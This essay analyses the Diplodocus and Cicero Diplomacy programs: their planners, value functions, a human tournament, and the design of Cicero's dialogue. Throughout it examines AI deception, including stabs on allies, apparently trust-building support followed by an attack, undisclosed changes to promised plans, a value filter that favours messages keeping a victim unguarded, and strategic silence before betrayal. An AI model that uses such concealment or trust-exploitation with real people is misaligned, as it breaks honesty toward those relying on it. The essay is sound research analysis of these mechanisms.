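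In Diplodocus-High's training, the ally would retaliate 75% of the time on average, so the stab would be worth about 31%, less than loyalty. In Diplodocus-Low's training, the ally would retaliate only 40% of the time on average, so the stab would be worth about 41%. Diplodocus-High would therefore learn to leave the ally alone and Diplodocus-Low would learn to attack, although they had the same anchor. Against people who retaliated 80% of the time, leaving the ally alone would be the right choice.

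The search and the training depended on each other. The new search did at most slightly better than search without an anchor when the networks had only imitated people, but far better when they had been trained through anchored self-play.

During training, Diplodocus-High scored increasingly well against six copies of a human-like program, while its policy network continued to predict human moves well in about 630 games held back from training. DORA had drifted away from human play in the same test. But the test measured the network's predictions, and the moves Diplodocus finally chose could be much less typical of people.

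### The tournament

The researchers organised 200 games, each with one program and six people, and four programs played 50 games each. They recruited 62 participants, from beginners to experts, through webDiplomacy and Diplomacy mailing lists, and paid them by the hour so that nobody would profit from colluding. The participants knew that every game included a program but not which player it was.

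Games ended at random, with a 20% chance at the start of each year from 1909 to 1912 and a 40% chance each year from 1913. The players knew these odds, and Diplodocus had trained with them. As in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a random ending, players could not know in advance which turn would be the last, when betrayal would be safe. But the contractor who ran the games ended roughly the first 80 too early, so the chance of those games continuing was lower than the players had been told.

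| Player | Games | Average score | Standard error | Rank by Elo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 50 | 27% | 4 points | 1 |
| Best-ranked human | 13 | 25% | 6 points | 2 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 50 | 26% | 4 points | 3 |
| BRBot | 50 | 23% | 4 points | 6 |
| DORA | 50 | 13% | 3 points | 32 |

BRBot is an approximate best response to the imitation policy. It trained to maximise its own score in games where the other six players followed that policy.

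Both versions of Diplodocus scored about three standard errors above the equal share of 14.3%. Their lead over BRBot is much less certain, since Diplodocus-High led by 4 points and the standard error of that gap is nearly 6. Bakhtin and colleagues accept that the tournament does not clearly separate Diplodocus from BRBot, or prove that Diplodocus is better than the best humans. Two people had higher averages, of 35% and 29%, but one played only two games and the other only one.

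The result was clearer in games against a mixed population of programs, where Diplodocus-Low scored 29%, Diplodocus-High 28% and BRBot 18% over 1,000 games each, all with a standard error of 1 point. Most of that population used either human imitation or a search built on it. Planning for human-like but competent players therefore seems to give a real advantage, even if the tournament was too small to measure it.

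### Which program the experts would ally with

The three experts who had found DORA weak used the same method to judge the other programs, and each read different games. When asked which program they would most like to work with, two chose Diplodocus-Low and one chose Diplodocus-High.

The expert who preferred Diplodocus-High noted that it let weak allies survive even when its units stood beside them and could easily have taken their centres. This is the clearest sign of patience in the experts' reviews, and it is what one would expect from a value function that had learned how much a stab can hurt the player who makes it. But the same expert thought that in other games it picked fights with everybody.

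Another expert described Diplodocus-High as "very much in it for itself" and wanted to work with it least. This expert liked how Diplodocus-Low supported other players' units, and thought a partner might be able to predict what would make it switch sides and exploit that. But Diplodocus-Low seemed to reconsider its alliances every turn, so it sometimes abandoned one before either side had gained anything.

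The third expert also chose Diplodocus-Low, for its clear signals and its good choice of allies. This expert found Diplodocus-High good at forming alliances but unable to adapt. If its preferred partner turned it down, it kept proposing the same alliance, sometimes to a player who was attacking it.

These comments fit the revenge example only loosely. Diplodocus-High seems to have been more persistent with its allies, but persisting with an unwilling partner is different from being patient. The experts also disagreed about how well Diplodocus-Low played. One called its play exceptional and another called it very weak, though they may have read games of different quality.

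Short memory could explain some of this behaviour. Diplodocus's networks receive no more history than DORA's did, and the program runs a new search every turn, so in that sense both versions reconsidered their alliances each time. An alliance lasts if the same partner keeps looking best. A program that has no record of a neighbour's three earlier refusals may well repeat the offer if the position still favours it.

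BRBot's signals may have had a similar cause. One expert complained that it offered friendship to every neighbour at once and still stabbed whenever it had an opening. The imitation policy in its training had the same short memory, so a friendly order could work on those players again soon after a betrayal that people would remember.

### Openings that relied on a neighbour

Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who helped develop Cicero, played against Diplodocus. Hood's *Zijlstra in Ridiculous Dip Game* mentions one game from Meta's tournament in which Zijlstra played England. Zijlstra later described the program's play in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of first-hand accounts of AI systems that surprised the people who worked with them.

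Germany usually relies on armies, but when Diplodocus played Germany, it built mainly fleets early on and went after Scandinavia. Fleets could do little to defend Germany on land, so the opening depended on France not attacking from the west. Most French players had a chance to attack and did not take it. Zijlstra attributes this to Germany having so many fleets that it did not look like a threat to them.

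Such an opening can make sense. Suppose, using invented numbers, that it brings Germany 30% if France stays away and 5% if France attacks, while a safer opening brings 20% either way. The risky opening is better on average as long as France attacks less than 40% of the time. A program whose copies were quick to attack an open border in training would avoid it. Diplodocus trained with players kept close to human habits, so it could have learned that France often doesn't attack.

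People may still refuse a gamble like this. Zijlstra adopted parts of the program's style, such as heading for Scandinavia or Iberia when under attack, but still wouldn't play the full German opening. He suspects it would raise his average, but he hates the thought of throwing away a game he could have done well in. More generally, Dharna and colleagues say that reinforcement learning favours the highest expected reward, while people often give more weight to the worst case. One of the three experts thought Diplodocus-Low took too many risks for tournament play.

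Zijlstra also recalls a game in which Diplodocus, as England, abandoned its entire homeland. Players can build new units only in their home centres, so it temporarily could not add to its forces. It later fought its way back and finished in a very strong position. A program that only counted its centres after each turn would hardly have abandoned its homeland. This is only one game, though, and Zijlstra doesn't say how much of the homeland England could have held.

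### The attack on Austria

In another game, Zijlstra played Austria and Diplodocus played Italy. Early on, Diplodocus moved into one of Austria's home centres, which players usually treat as an act of war. It then built two fleets, which Zijlstra took as a friendly sign, and repeatedly ordered its units to support Austrian ones in place, though this had no tactical purpose. Zijlstra read the support orders as an offer to work together. When he began to cooperate and left himself slightly open, Diplodocus "immediately launched a crippling attack".

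Diplodocus carries no plan from one turn to the next, although this looks like a plan to win Austria's trust and then exploit it. Each turn it searches again from the current board and recent orders, with no record of the previous search's goal. The opening invasion also makes it unlikely that Diplodocus planned from the start to gain that trust.

The friendly orders may have been little more than habit. When a unit has nothing useful to do, holding still and supporting a neighbour are worth almost the same, so the anchor could still influence Diplodocus's choice between them. People often support a neighbour's unit as a sign of goodwill, so Diplodocus may have done the same. When Austria later opened its border, a new search found that attacking had become the better move. On this account, the friendship made the betrayal possible but was otherwise unconnected to it.

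But choosing afresh each turn can also produce a real set-up, because the value function estimates results beyond the next turn. Suppose Austria leaves its border open 40% of the time after friendly support and 10% of the time without it, and an open border is worth 10 points to Italy. Friendly support is then worth an extra 3 points on average. If the players in training responded to support as people do, the value function could have learned to assign a higher value to a board after friendly support. Diplodocus would then choose support one turn and attack the next, without evaluating the two moves together.

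The same training could also have taught it to value a lasting alliance with Austria, if human-like neighbours punished betrayal often enough. The attack suggests that in this position it valued the immediate gain more than the rest of the alliance. That may have been correct, because a crippled Austria could do little to retaliate and, since players were anonymous, Zijlstra could not hold a grudge against the program in the next game.

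A test could help to decide between habit and a learned set-up. A co-author of the Cicero paper wrote in a comment on a blog post by Zvi that Meta had released its code and models. A researcher could use them to compare the value of supporting Austria with that of holding still in a position like the one before the friendly orders. If the two were almost equal, and the preference for support disappeared when λ was set to zero, habit would be the better explanation. If support was clearly worth more, the researcher could vary how readily Austria opened its border in later turns and measure how much of the extra value came from the chance to attack.

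## How Cicero's planner weighed loyalty against betrayal

Diplodocus could judge its neighbours' intentions only from their moves. Cicero also talked to them, so its planner had to decide how much to rely on what they said and whether to do what Cicero had said it would. In Cicero's version of piKL, the anchor policy took the conversation as input, so the human tendency to keep promises could influence Cicero's choices directly, but only weakly. Most of Cicero's loyalty must have come from its estimates of the final score, and the network that made those estimates never received messages.

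### One turn through the planner

Bakhtin and colleagues built the anchor policy by training a language model on human games to predict every player's orders. The model based its predictions on the board, recent orders and only those messages that one player had sent or received. Cicero reran its planner whenever it sent or received a message, and at the end of the turn it played the orders from the latest run.

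The planner first cut each player's enormous set of possible actions to 35. It drew 30 from the anchor policy and another 30 from a second policy network, which had learned through self-play without messages and could suggest strong moves that people overlook. Of these 60, it kept the 35 that the anchor policy rated most likely. This shortlist alone could keep Cicero loyal, because a betrayal that people would almost never try might be left out, however much Cicero would gain from it.

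Playing the most likely action under the anchor policy would have been dangerous, because other players could manipulate a policy that only imitates. In one test position, with the program playing England, the imitation policy gave a probability of about 94% to convoying an army to Norway. The researchers then added a message from Russia: "Thanks for agreeing to convoy your army to Bel this turn!" England had not agreed to this, but the policy now gave 85% to a convoy to Belgium, which Russia would much prefer. In human games, players rarely send such thanks without a real agreement. The researchers suspect that the model had learned that the thanks and the move go together, but not that the agreement causes both. Meta AI's announcement, *CICERO* (2022), describes the same trick with a player who talks a unit out of Paris.

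The planner therefore also considered what each action was worth to the player making it. It did this for one other player at a time, because conversations are private. If Cicero, playing Italy, talks to Austria about moving to Venice, France doesn't know about the plan and can't respond to it. A search that gave all seven players the same information would let France respond anyway.

To predict Austria's orders, the planner ran 256 rounds of piKL between Austria and Cicero alone, with anchor policies based on their conversation. In each round, it drew an action for each of them, and the self-play policy filled in orders for the other five players to fit those two actions. The value function then estimated the final scores from the resulting position. The planner repeated this for each of the other players.

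In every round, each of the two drew its λ from six values between 0.001 and 0.3, each about three times the one before. The researchers raised all six values in positions where the players' prospects could swing widely, because people seemed less sensitive to a given difference in value in those positions. As with Diplodocus, they used a higher λ on the first turn, which for Cicero was ten times the usual value.

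Cicero did not separately judge whether a message was a lie. Suppose Austria has promised to leave Italy alone, and the anchor policy makes keeping that promise 12 times as likely as breaking it. If Austria would gain 0.05 by attacking, the chance that it attacks, averaged over the six values of λ, is 57%. If it would lose 0.05, the chance is 2%. Cicero therefore gave the same promise far more weight when Austria had an interest in keeping it.

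This left the planner with six separate predictions, although the other players might have made arrangements that Cicero had not heard about. Germany, for example, may have promised to support a French army into either the Ruhr or Munich. If Cicero gives the two attacks equal probability and predicts each player's moves independently, then in half of the combinations Cicero considers, Germany will support one attack while France makes the other.

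To correct this, the planner drew 1,000 combinations of orders and gave each a weight:

weight = (probability of the combination under the joint self-play policy) ÷ (product of the separate probabilities under the same policy)

Suppose the joint policy gives a probability of 45% to each of the two matching combinations and 5% to each mismatch. Each country's two options have a probability of 50% on their own, so multiplying them gives 25% for every combination. Dividing the joint probabilities by 25% gives the matching combinations a weight of 1.8 and the mismatches a weight of 0.2. With these weights, the planner expects Germany and France to act together 90% of the time.

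Finally, the planner chose the action a with the highest total of

u(a) + λ · ln τ(a)

Here u(a) is the expected final score if Cicero plays a and the others follow the weighted predictions, τ(a) is the probability of a under the anchor policy, and λ is 0.003. The chosen action is the most probable one under the piKL formula given earlier. Like DORA and Diplodocus, the planner searched only one turn ahead and relied on the value function to estimate the effect of later turns.

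### The price of breaking a deal

Suppose that keeping a deal is worth 0.200 to Cicero and has a probability of 0.60 under the anchor policy, while a stab has a probability of 0.05. Keeping the deal then comes to

0.200 + 0.003 × ln 0.60 = 0.1985

If the stab is worth V, it comes to

V + 0.003 × ln 0.05 = V − 0.0090

The stab wins if V is above about 0.2075, so to overcome the anchor it has to be worth about 0.0075 more than loyalty, or three quarters of a percentage point of the final score. That is less than an eighth of what a player can gain by taking one centre in a balanced position. If six players have five centres each and the seventh has four, a player who takes one centre from a neighbour with five raises its score from 15.1% to 21.4% if the game stops there.

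An explicit promise would make a stab rarer in human play, which would increase the planner's penalty for stabbing, but only slowly. In this table, the probability of keeping the deal stays at 0.60.

| Probability of the stab under the anchor policy | Extra value the stab needs |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0075 |
| 0.005 | 0.0144 |
| 0.0005 | 0.0213 |

Every tenfold drop in the probability that a human would stab adds about 0.007 to the advantage the stab needs. Even if only one person in 2,000 would break the promise in this position, Cicero would break it for a gain of slightly over two percentage points, provided the stab was still on the shortlist. With the λ that Diplodocus used for its own moves, 0.0001, the stab in the first row would need an advantage of only 0.00025, so Cicero did keep closer to human habits than its predecessor. The paper leaves it unclear whether the adjustment for volatile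 positions also applied to this last step. If it did, and doubled λ, the required advantage in the first row would rise to 0.015.

The researchers say this small λ makes Cicero prefer, among actions of similar value, those more consistent with the dialogue. In the case of the false thanks, if Russia's message left the convoy to Belgium at 85% probability and the one to Norway at 5%, Cicero would still go to Norway if that was worth at least 0.0085 more. Bakhtin and colleagues write that planning eliminates the weakness. This is right when falling for the trick would hurt Cicero badly, but if the two convoys were worth nearly the same, Russia's message could still determine which one Cicero chose.

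Conversation had a second and often larger influence through Cicero's predictions of what the other players would do that turn. A friendly exchange might raise the chance of a partner's support, making a joint attack more valuable. But a partner who seemed to trust Cicero might also be more likely to leave a border open, which could make a stab more valuable. Suppose keeping the deal is worth 0.200, while a stab is worth 0.26 against an open border and 0.15 against a defended one. If the planner puts the chance of an open border at 40%, the stab is worth 0.194, and Cicero keeps the deal. If reassuring messages raise that chance to 80%, the stab is worth 0.238. The same messages might make a stab ten times rarer under the anchor policy, but that adds only 0.007 to the penalty for stabbing, compared with the 0.044 increase in its value.

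### A peace offer to England

Bakhtin and colleagues illustrate the planner with a position in which Cicero, playing France, is stuck in a war with England that both would benefit from ending. Cicero has just offered peace so that England can concentrate on Russia and France on Italy. The researchers tested three replies to this offer.

In one version, England agrees to leave the English Channel if the French fleet goes back to the North Atlantic. Cicero then predicts an 85% chance that the English fleet will withdraw to the North Sea. It pulls its own fleet back as agreed and starts moving its armies away from the coast.

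If England instead refuses, complaining that France has fought it all game and might stab it, Cicero predicts that England will attack about 90% of the time. Cicero sends its own fleet to attack Edinburgh and keeps its armies where they can defend the coast.

In its third reply, England accepts the peace but asks France to move its units out of Kiel and Holland as well. Cicero withdraws the fleet but keeps its armies on the coast. It won't give up the two regions because that would leave it too exposed.

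The board is the same each time, so these differences come from the reply. When England agrees, Cicero takes a risk, because it leaves its coast badly defended and England's promise may be false. The request about Kiel and Holland may make compliance more likely through the anchor policy, but the value function rates the resulting position too low to justify it.

England's refusal bears most directly on reputation. England won't make peace because of how France behaved earlier in the game, and Cicero takes this into account as soon as England says so. But England's trust is already lost by then, and to weigh that loss in advance, the planner would have had to foresee such a refusal on the turns when it was deciding to fight England. The position was also hand-picked as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often Cicero judged such replies correctly.

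### Where the later cost of a stab could enter

Cicero's value function took as input the current and previous boards, recent orders, the season, the year, the scoring system and whether the game allowed messages. It did not take the messages themselves as input.

If Cicero, as France, marches into Munich, the new board shows a French army there, and the latest orders show how it arrived. The estimate for France can therefore include the damage that retaliation usually causes. This is the main way the later harm from a betrayal could affect Cicero's decision beforehand.

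Cicero's value function could not distinguish an attack that broke a promise from one that did not. It received the same input whether France had promised to stay out of Munich or had promised nothing, so it had to give both cases the same estimate. At best, that estimate was an average over both kinds of attack.

The late-game stab described earlier shows how this could go wrong. Loyalty was worth 35.8%, while the stab was worth 51.7% without retaliation and 24.7% with it. Suppose victims retaliate 80% of the time if the attacker broke a promise and 50% of the time otherwise, and that one attack in five breaks a promise. The value function would learn the average retaliation rate, 56%, and value the stab at 36.6%, slightly above loyalty. After a promise, the stab is worth only 30.1%, which is less than loyalty.

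The stab now appears to be worth about 0.0077 more than loyalty. With the anchor probabilities from the first example, 0.60 for loyalty and 0.05 for the stab, that advantage would just exceed the required 0.0075, and Cicero would make a serious mistake. If the promise had made the stab ten times rarer in human play, the required advantage would be 0.0144 and Cicero would stay loyal. Human players know the consequences of breaking a promise, so the anchor policy, which reflects their play, would have corrected the value function's error. But this works only when the mistaken advantage is small.

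A partner's angry messages could affect Cicero's plans on later turns. If Germany writes a furious message after losing Munich, the anchor policy takes it as input, and the planner can prepare for a German attack. But no such message existed while France was still deciding whether to attack, and the planner had no step to simulate one. Conversation did give Cicero a longer memory than Diplodocus had. An accusation could remain in the anchor policy's input for several turns after the attack had dropped out of the recent orders, although the model had limited room for text and eventually lost the oldest messages.

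The intents behind Cicero's messages were plans for both Cicero and its correspondent, covering the current turn and the turns up to the next round of movement. The planner chose only the current turn's actions. For the later turns, Cicero used a model that predicted what people would be likely to talk about doing. The researchers thought choosing the best future actions mattered less because the future was so uncertain, and skipping that step saved time in games with five-minute turns.

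This affects how to read Cicero's talk of long alliances. In a test game, Cicero as Austria encouraged Italy to attack Turkey by sea and discussed whether Italy should go east or west in the long run. Bakhtin and colleagues present this as building an alliance by discussing longer-term strategy, and the discussion may well have helped bring the two together. But any later moves in the intent behind such a message were moves that people typically plan, and the planner had not compared several years of partnership with an early betrayal.

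The paper acknowledges that Cicero reasoned about dialogue only in terms of what players would do on the current turn, and did not model how its messages might affect a relationship over the whole game. Its value function did look to the end of the game, but it estimated the later consequences of moves, and captured those of messages only as far as the players' moves revealed them.

Adam Lerer, one of the researchers, made a similar point about lying. *Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI* quotes him as saying that Cicero "wasn't very good at reasoning about the long-term cost of lying", meaning how much a particular lie would hurt later cooperation with the same player. He gave this as a reason why the team had abandoned deception and kept Cicero from lying deliberately.

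Meta AI's announcement goes further than the paper, saying that Cicero can work out that it will need a certain player later in the game and then devise a strategy to win that player's favour. Some of Cicero's behaviour might look like this, because the value function could favour a position in which a neighbour is likely to be useful later, and the dialogue model could produce the friendly messages people send such neighbours. But nothing in the published design evaluates a message by the goodwill it would earn in later years of the game. The paper is the better source here because it describes each step of the calculation and states the limitation outright.

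Andrew Goff, a three-time Diplomacy world champion who worked on Cicero, thought it tended to give backstabbing a low value and did clearly better when it worked honestly with allies over the long term. *Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI* treats this with some caution, because Goff seems to be an unusually cooperative player. Even if he is right, Cicero need not have had any model of trust, since its value function could have learned to account for retaliation.

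### Learning the value of an ally without messages

Having copies of Cicero talk to each other through millions of training positions would have taken an enormous amount of computation, so the researchers left conversation out of self-play. But people use messages to coordinate, and a value function trained on players who never coordinated would underestimate what an ally is worth.

In the earlier game, where two allies must attack in the same place, suppose that pairs of people agree to attack in the north 50% of the time and in the south otherwise. An imitation policy that predicts each player separately learns that each attacks in the north 50% of the time. If it draws their moves independently, the allies attack in different places half of the time. If a joint attack is worth 30% and a failed one is worth 10%, the alliance seems to be worth 20%. Its true value is 30%, because the two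 always agree beforehand. If a stab is worth 25%, a program will betray its ally if it uses the lower estimate but not if it uses the correct one.

Cicero's self-play used a joint anchor policy to preserve this pattern. The researchers trained a network on human games, without the players' messages, to predict the orders of all seven players together. It predicted the orders one at a time, each based partly on the ones before it. The network learned, for example, that when a French unit attacks Belgium, an English fleet may well be supporting it.

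Training then favoured combinations of orders in proportion to

τ(a) · exp(Σ Qᵢ(aᵢ) ÷ λ)

In this formula, a is a combination of all seven players' actions, τ(a) is its probability under the joint anchor policy, and Qᵢ(aᵢ) is the expected value to player i of their own action. λ was 0.03. If two allies usually go north together in human play, the formula keeps that combination likely and keeps it unlikely that one goes north and the other south. If players acted independently in human games, the formula would be the same as ordinary piKL.

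Seven players with 35 actions each have more than 60 billion combinations, so the program could not calculate the probability of every one. It sampled actions for each player separately and then reweighted the combinations, much as the planner did during a real game. At each turn of self-play, it moved the policy network a small step towards the improved combinations and the value function towards the scores they led to. The anchor policy stayed fixed, as in Diplodocus's training.

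The researchers checked whether this worked by giving the same kind of agent different value functions. They tested each version against six imitation agents that coordinated their orders, and in a population of agents that searched for good moves independently.

| How the value function learned | Score against six coordinating imitation agents | Score among independent search agents |
|---|---|---|
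| From human games, players predicted separately | 45% | 17% |
| From human games, players predicted jointly | 46% | 15% |
| Diplodocus's self-play | 47% | 26% |
| Cicero's self-play | 55% | 22% |

The error margins are about one point. Cicero's value function was clearly the best against players who coordinated, while Diplodocus's was hardly better than one trained on human games. Against players who acted independently, the order was reversed, as one would expect if Cicero's value estimates had come to depend on coordination that was absent. Joint prediction without self-play made almost no difference against coordinating players, so the advantage seems to have required both.

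In a separate comparison, one policy controlled six players against a single search agent. An imitation policy scored a combined 47% for the six when it predicted their actions separately and 52% when it predicted them jointly, while Cicero's self-play policy scored 54%. Much of the benefit of acting together was therefore already present in the human orders, even without the conversations that produced it.

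Reinforcement learning also improved the complete program. In 280 simulated games against six agents that imitated human orders and messages, Cicero had an average score of 32.0%. With a value function learned only from human games, it averaged 25.8%. An equal share among seven players would be 14.3%, so the version without reinforcement learning already had about two thirds of Cicero's advantage over that share. Against six full copies of Cicero, the same version scored 8.2%.

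These results show that self-play improved the estimates, but not that it made Cicero more patient. A better value function might give a lower rating to a stab that looks attractive now but is dangerous, or a higher rating to a safe one that human players would miss. Bakhtin and colleagues report scores for these comparisons, but not how often each version betrayed an ally. The imitation agents were also easy to win over by sending them many messages, so they are a poor guide to how a betrayed person would respond.

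The value function could learn how much a betrayal hurts the betrayer only if players in training retaliated about as often as people do. In *On the Diplomacy AI*, Zvi argues from a recorded game between one person and six copies of Cicero that the copies retaliated far less than people would. Noam Brown, a co-author of the Cicero paper, replied that the team had not designed Cicero for games in which a person knows that the other six players are programs. In anonymous games, people must allow for the possibility that any player will retaliate, which protects Cicero even if it rarely retaliates.

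Cicero could be forgiving in real games and still have learned from vengeful players. In the earlier example, people retaliate 80% of the time although doing so loses them half a percentage point. In self-play, with λ at 0.03, the victim would retaliate 77% of the time. Cicero itself, with λ at 0.003, would not retaliate at all, because human habit would add only about 0.004 to the value of retaliating, less than the 0.005 it would lose. The copies in the recorded game used the lower setting, so their mildness doesn't show that Cicero had learned to expect mild victims.

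### When everyone knows the last year

The paper does not break down Cicero's attacks on allies by year, so any effect of the known 1908 deadline on its loyalty can only be inferred from how the planner worked. The value function received the year as an input. If its training games had the same deadline, it could have learned that an ally betrayed late in the game has little time to retaliate, which would have raised the value it assigned to late betrayals.

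To see the size of the effect in the late-game stab, suppose loyalty stays at 35.8%, the anchor policy makes loyalty 12 times as likely as the stab, and the chance of successful retaliation falls as the game nears its end.

| Turn | Chance of retaliation in time | Value of the stab | Stab rate in self-play | Cicero's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fall 1906 | 80% | 30.1% | 1% | Loyalty |
| Fall 1907 | 50% | 38.2% | 16% | Stab |
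| Fall 1908 | 0% | 51.7% | 94% | Stab |

Cicero changes sides a year before most players in its training would, because its λ is ten times lower than theirs. In reality, loyalty would also lose value as the deadline approached. If an ally is very likely to stab in fall 1908, the alliance is worth less in 1907, so stabbing first becomes more attractive. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, this reasoning extends back to the first round. Here, human habit would weaken this effect, because a player in training who stabs only 16% of the time in fall 1907 still gives an ally good reason to cooperate in 1906.

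An alliance would therefore most likely hold for most of the game and become fragile in the last year or two. The anchor policy may have expected more loyalty in 1908 than the deadline justified, since many of the human games behind it presumably continued past that year. But it would do little to protect the alliance then, because in this example it could not outweigh an advantage greater than 0.0075.

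Zvi also thinks, based on the recorded game, that Cicero adjusted to the deadline, while people tend to plan backward from it only late in the game. He points to a moment in 1907 when the human player suddenly took the approaching end into account. This was one game against opponents known to be programs, and it doesn't measure how often Cicero stabbed.

A co-author of the Cicero paper disagreed in a comment on Zvi's blog. He thought ending games in 1908 rather than, say, 1910 had hurt Cicero, because it handled endgame tactics well. Zvi answered that he did not expect people to misplay the endgame, and that a known end changes the turns before it. Both claims could be true, since an early deadline could have deprived Cicero of turns in which it would have outplayed people and also given it more reason to betray its allies in the turns it did have.

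## How Cicero's messages handled promises, silence and betrayal

The planner chose Cicero's orders, and a separate dialogue model turned them into conversation. Cicero's developers tried to make every message match the orders Cicero planned when it sent the message. But Cicero could change those orders a minute later, and it was not required to tell the player who had relied on them. Much of the argument over whether Cicero was honest comes from these undisclosed changes.

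### Matching words to orders

The researchers trained the dialogue model on text from the internet and then on nearly 13 million messages from 40,408 human games. It learned to predict the next message a player would send, given the board, the conversation so far and the player's rating. During play, the researchers always set the rating to the top level so that Cicero would imitate better players.

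A model trained only this way would learn to lie, because people lie in Diplomacy. Suppose a French player who is about to attack Belgium writes to England, "I won't touch Belgium." If the training data paired this message with the orders France then played, the model would learn that a player planning to take Belgium should promise to stay out.

Bakhtin and colleagues instead paired each message with an intent, the orders the sender and recipient would most likely play if neither wrote anything more. In the Belgium example, France's message suggests orders that leave Belgium alone, so those are the intent. The dialogue model then learns to write "I won't touch Belgium" when the plan is to stay out. This also handles players who meant what they wrote but later changed their plans, since nothing written after a message affects its intent.

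Human players had not recorded their intents, so the researchers trained another model to infer them. To infer the sender's orders, they gave it everything the sender had written or received up to that message. To infer the recipient's, they gave it only the conversation between the two. They also added a line from each player saying they had entered those orders, so that the model would treat the orders as settled. In a small set of messages the researchers had labelled by hand, the inferred orders included the ones under discussion 97% of the time, compared with 77% for a simpler method.

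This model would have learned to discount promises if it had trained on many broken ones. To find turns on which somebody had probably lied, the researchers computed a lie score:

lie score = max over i, j of Σ P(player i sends complaint m to player j)

The sum runs over a set of complaints such as "you lied to me last turn", and the score is the highest total for any pair of players. P is a dialogue model's estimate of the probability that the complaint would open the next turn, given what the players had said and the resulting position, so a turn can score high even if nobody complained. If France promises to stay out of Munich and then moves in, a complaint from Germany becomes much more likely and the score rises. The researchers removed the highest-scoring 5% of turns from the intent model's training data.

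The score can miss a lie the victim would not have noticed, and it can flag a player who made a promise in good faith and then changed plans. It also shows that a dialogue model had learned something about how people react to betrayal. The researchers used this to clean their data, but Cicero's planner did not use it to estimate the consequences of a stab.

During play, Cicero's half of the intent for the current turn was the action the planner had just chosen. For the other player's half, Cicero chose the action that was best for itself among those that were reasonably likely, both according to the planner's prediction and as something people would discuss at that point. An action counted as reasonably likely if it was at least a tenth as probable as the most likely one.

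Cicero's suggestions could therefore be sincere and still serve Cicero first. In an example from Meta, Cicero, playing Austria, advised Italy to move an army from Venice to Piedmont. The move helped Italy guard against France, but it also took the army away from Trieste, an Austrian supply centre bordering Venice. Cicero's advice, as Meta quotes it, does not mention Trieste.

Two experts, both co-authors of the paper, checked how well the intents worked in 126 situations they had chosen as interesting. They judged 93% of the messages consistent with Cicero's plan, compared with 83% for a model given the board state but no intents. The messages had not yet been filtered, so the filters could still have removed some of those that contradicted the plan.

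### How a sincere promise could fail

Because Cicero reran its planner after every message, a promise could match the plan when Cicero sent it and contradict the plan soon afterwards.

Suppose Cicero, playing France, plans to stay out of Munich and tells Germany so. Germany is relieved and replies that it will send its army east to fight Russia. When the planner runs again, Munich is more likely to be undefended. As in the earlier example of the open border, attacking can now be worth so much more than keeping the deal that the anchor policy doesn't prevent it.

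Cicero did not lie in this exchange, but Germany's belief in the promise made it worth breaking. A message from a third player, such as an offer from Italy to support the attack, could have the same effect.

The essay *We Need to Talk About Cicero* uses a comparison with flatmates to distinguish lying from changing one's mind. Someone who has secretly signed for another flat but lets you believe you will live together is deceiving you. Someone who agrees to share a flat and is then offered a dream job in another town has changed plans, but a decent person would tell you at once so that you could look for somebody else. Cicero had no equivalent step. Any new message to Germany would have to match the new plan, and a message that revealed the plan would warn Germany of the attack.

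Cicero's planner chose orders only for the current turn, so promises about later turns had less planning behind them. In the test game where Cicero, as Austria, encouraged Italy to attack Turkey, Italy said it would need help in 1902, and Cicero answered that it was happy to give it. In 1902 the planner would choose orders again, and the promise could affect its choice only through the anchor policy and the planner's predictions of what Italy would do.

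### Two filters with opposite effects

The dialogue model sometimes produced messages that didn't match Cicero's planned actions, so Cicero checked each candidate message before sending it. The consistency filter used a model that predicted orders from conversation to compare the probability of Cicero's planned action with and without the message. If Cicero is playing France and plans to enter Munich, the sentence "I'll stay out of Munich" lowers the predicted probability of that move, and the filter rejects the message.

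Bakhtin and colleagues set the filter's threshold using 1,013 messages from five games that an early version of Cicero had played against people. Annotators found that 20 of the messages contradicted the intent. The filter caught 13 of these (65%) but also rejected 24% of the other messages, or about 18 acceptable messages for each contradiction it caught. A Diplomacy expert who reviewed five self-play games thought this loss was minor because much of what the filter removed was bad or generic.

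Of the messages that passed, about 0.9% still contradicted the plan. Cicero sent about 130 messages per game in the league, so at that rate roughly one message per game would have been false about its current orders. The estimate is rough because it rests on 20 cases and an early version of the program, and Cicero's other filters may have stopped some of the seven that got through.

The filter may also have been weakest against the most surprising betrayals. Its threshold was a drop of 0.005, apparently in the plain probability of the planned action. If a false reassurance cut an attack's probability from 0.05 to 0.01, the drop would be 0.04 and the filter would reject the message. But if the attack's probability was only 0.0005 to begin with, no message could lower it by 0.005, so the reassurance would pass.

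The second filter, called the value filter, dealt with the opposite problem of true messages that reveal too much. For each of eight candidate messages, it added the message to the conversation, used piKL to predict the recipient's orders again, and calculated the resulting value of Cicero's planned action. It removed messages only if the best and worst candidates differed by at least 0.007 of the total score, or by a factor of at least 1.1, which happened about 15% of the time. In those cases, it removed the three lowest-rated messages, and Cicero picked at random from the rest.

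Here is how the two filters might treat three messages to Germany when Cicero plans to attack Munich. As in the earlier example, the attack is worth 0.26 if Munich is open and 0.15 if it is defended.

| Message | Chance that Munich stays open | Value of the attack | Filter likely to reject it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A warning that France is coming | 20% | 0.172 | Value |
| A question about Russia's plans | 80% | 0.238 | Neither |
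| A promise to stay out | 90% | 0.249 | Consistency |

The value filter rates the false promise highest because it does the most to keep Munich undefended. Only the intent and the consistency filter work against it. The message that passes both the value and consistency filters is true, or at least not false, and avoids the subject of Munich. If the consistency filter misses a false promise, the value filter will not block it.

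To test whether the value filter improved Cicero's diplomacy, the researchers asked experts to compare messages from 127 situations, pairing one that the filter had kept with one it had rejected. When the experts had a preference, they chose the kept message 62% of the time. This is better than chance but far from reliable, which may be why the researchers removed only the worst candidates instead of always sending the best one. The test did not measure whether the filter made Cicero more honest.

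Like the planner, the value filter considered only the recipient's orders for the current turn and the resulting position. It could measure how much a warning would weaken that turn's attack on Munich, but not whether a frank or misleading message would make Germany a better or worse partner two years later. *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences* cites Cicero as a system that learned to hide information without an explicit model of its opponent. This understates the filter, which explicitly predicted the recipient's response to each message.

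### Silence before an attack

In the collection by Dharna and colleagues, Zijlstra, the expert player who worked on Cicero, reports that it often stopped writing to a player when it planned to stab them or do something that would clearly annoy them. It generated messages that were honest about its plan, and the filter for strategic value rejected them all. Cicero sometimes went silent in the same way when an ally turned down its plan and proposed one that was worse for Cicero.

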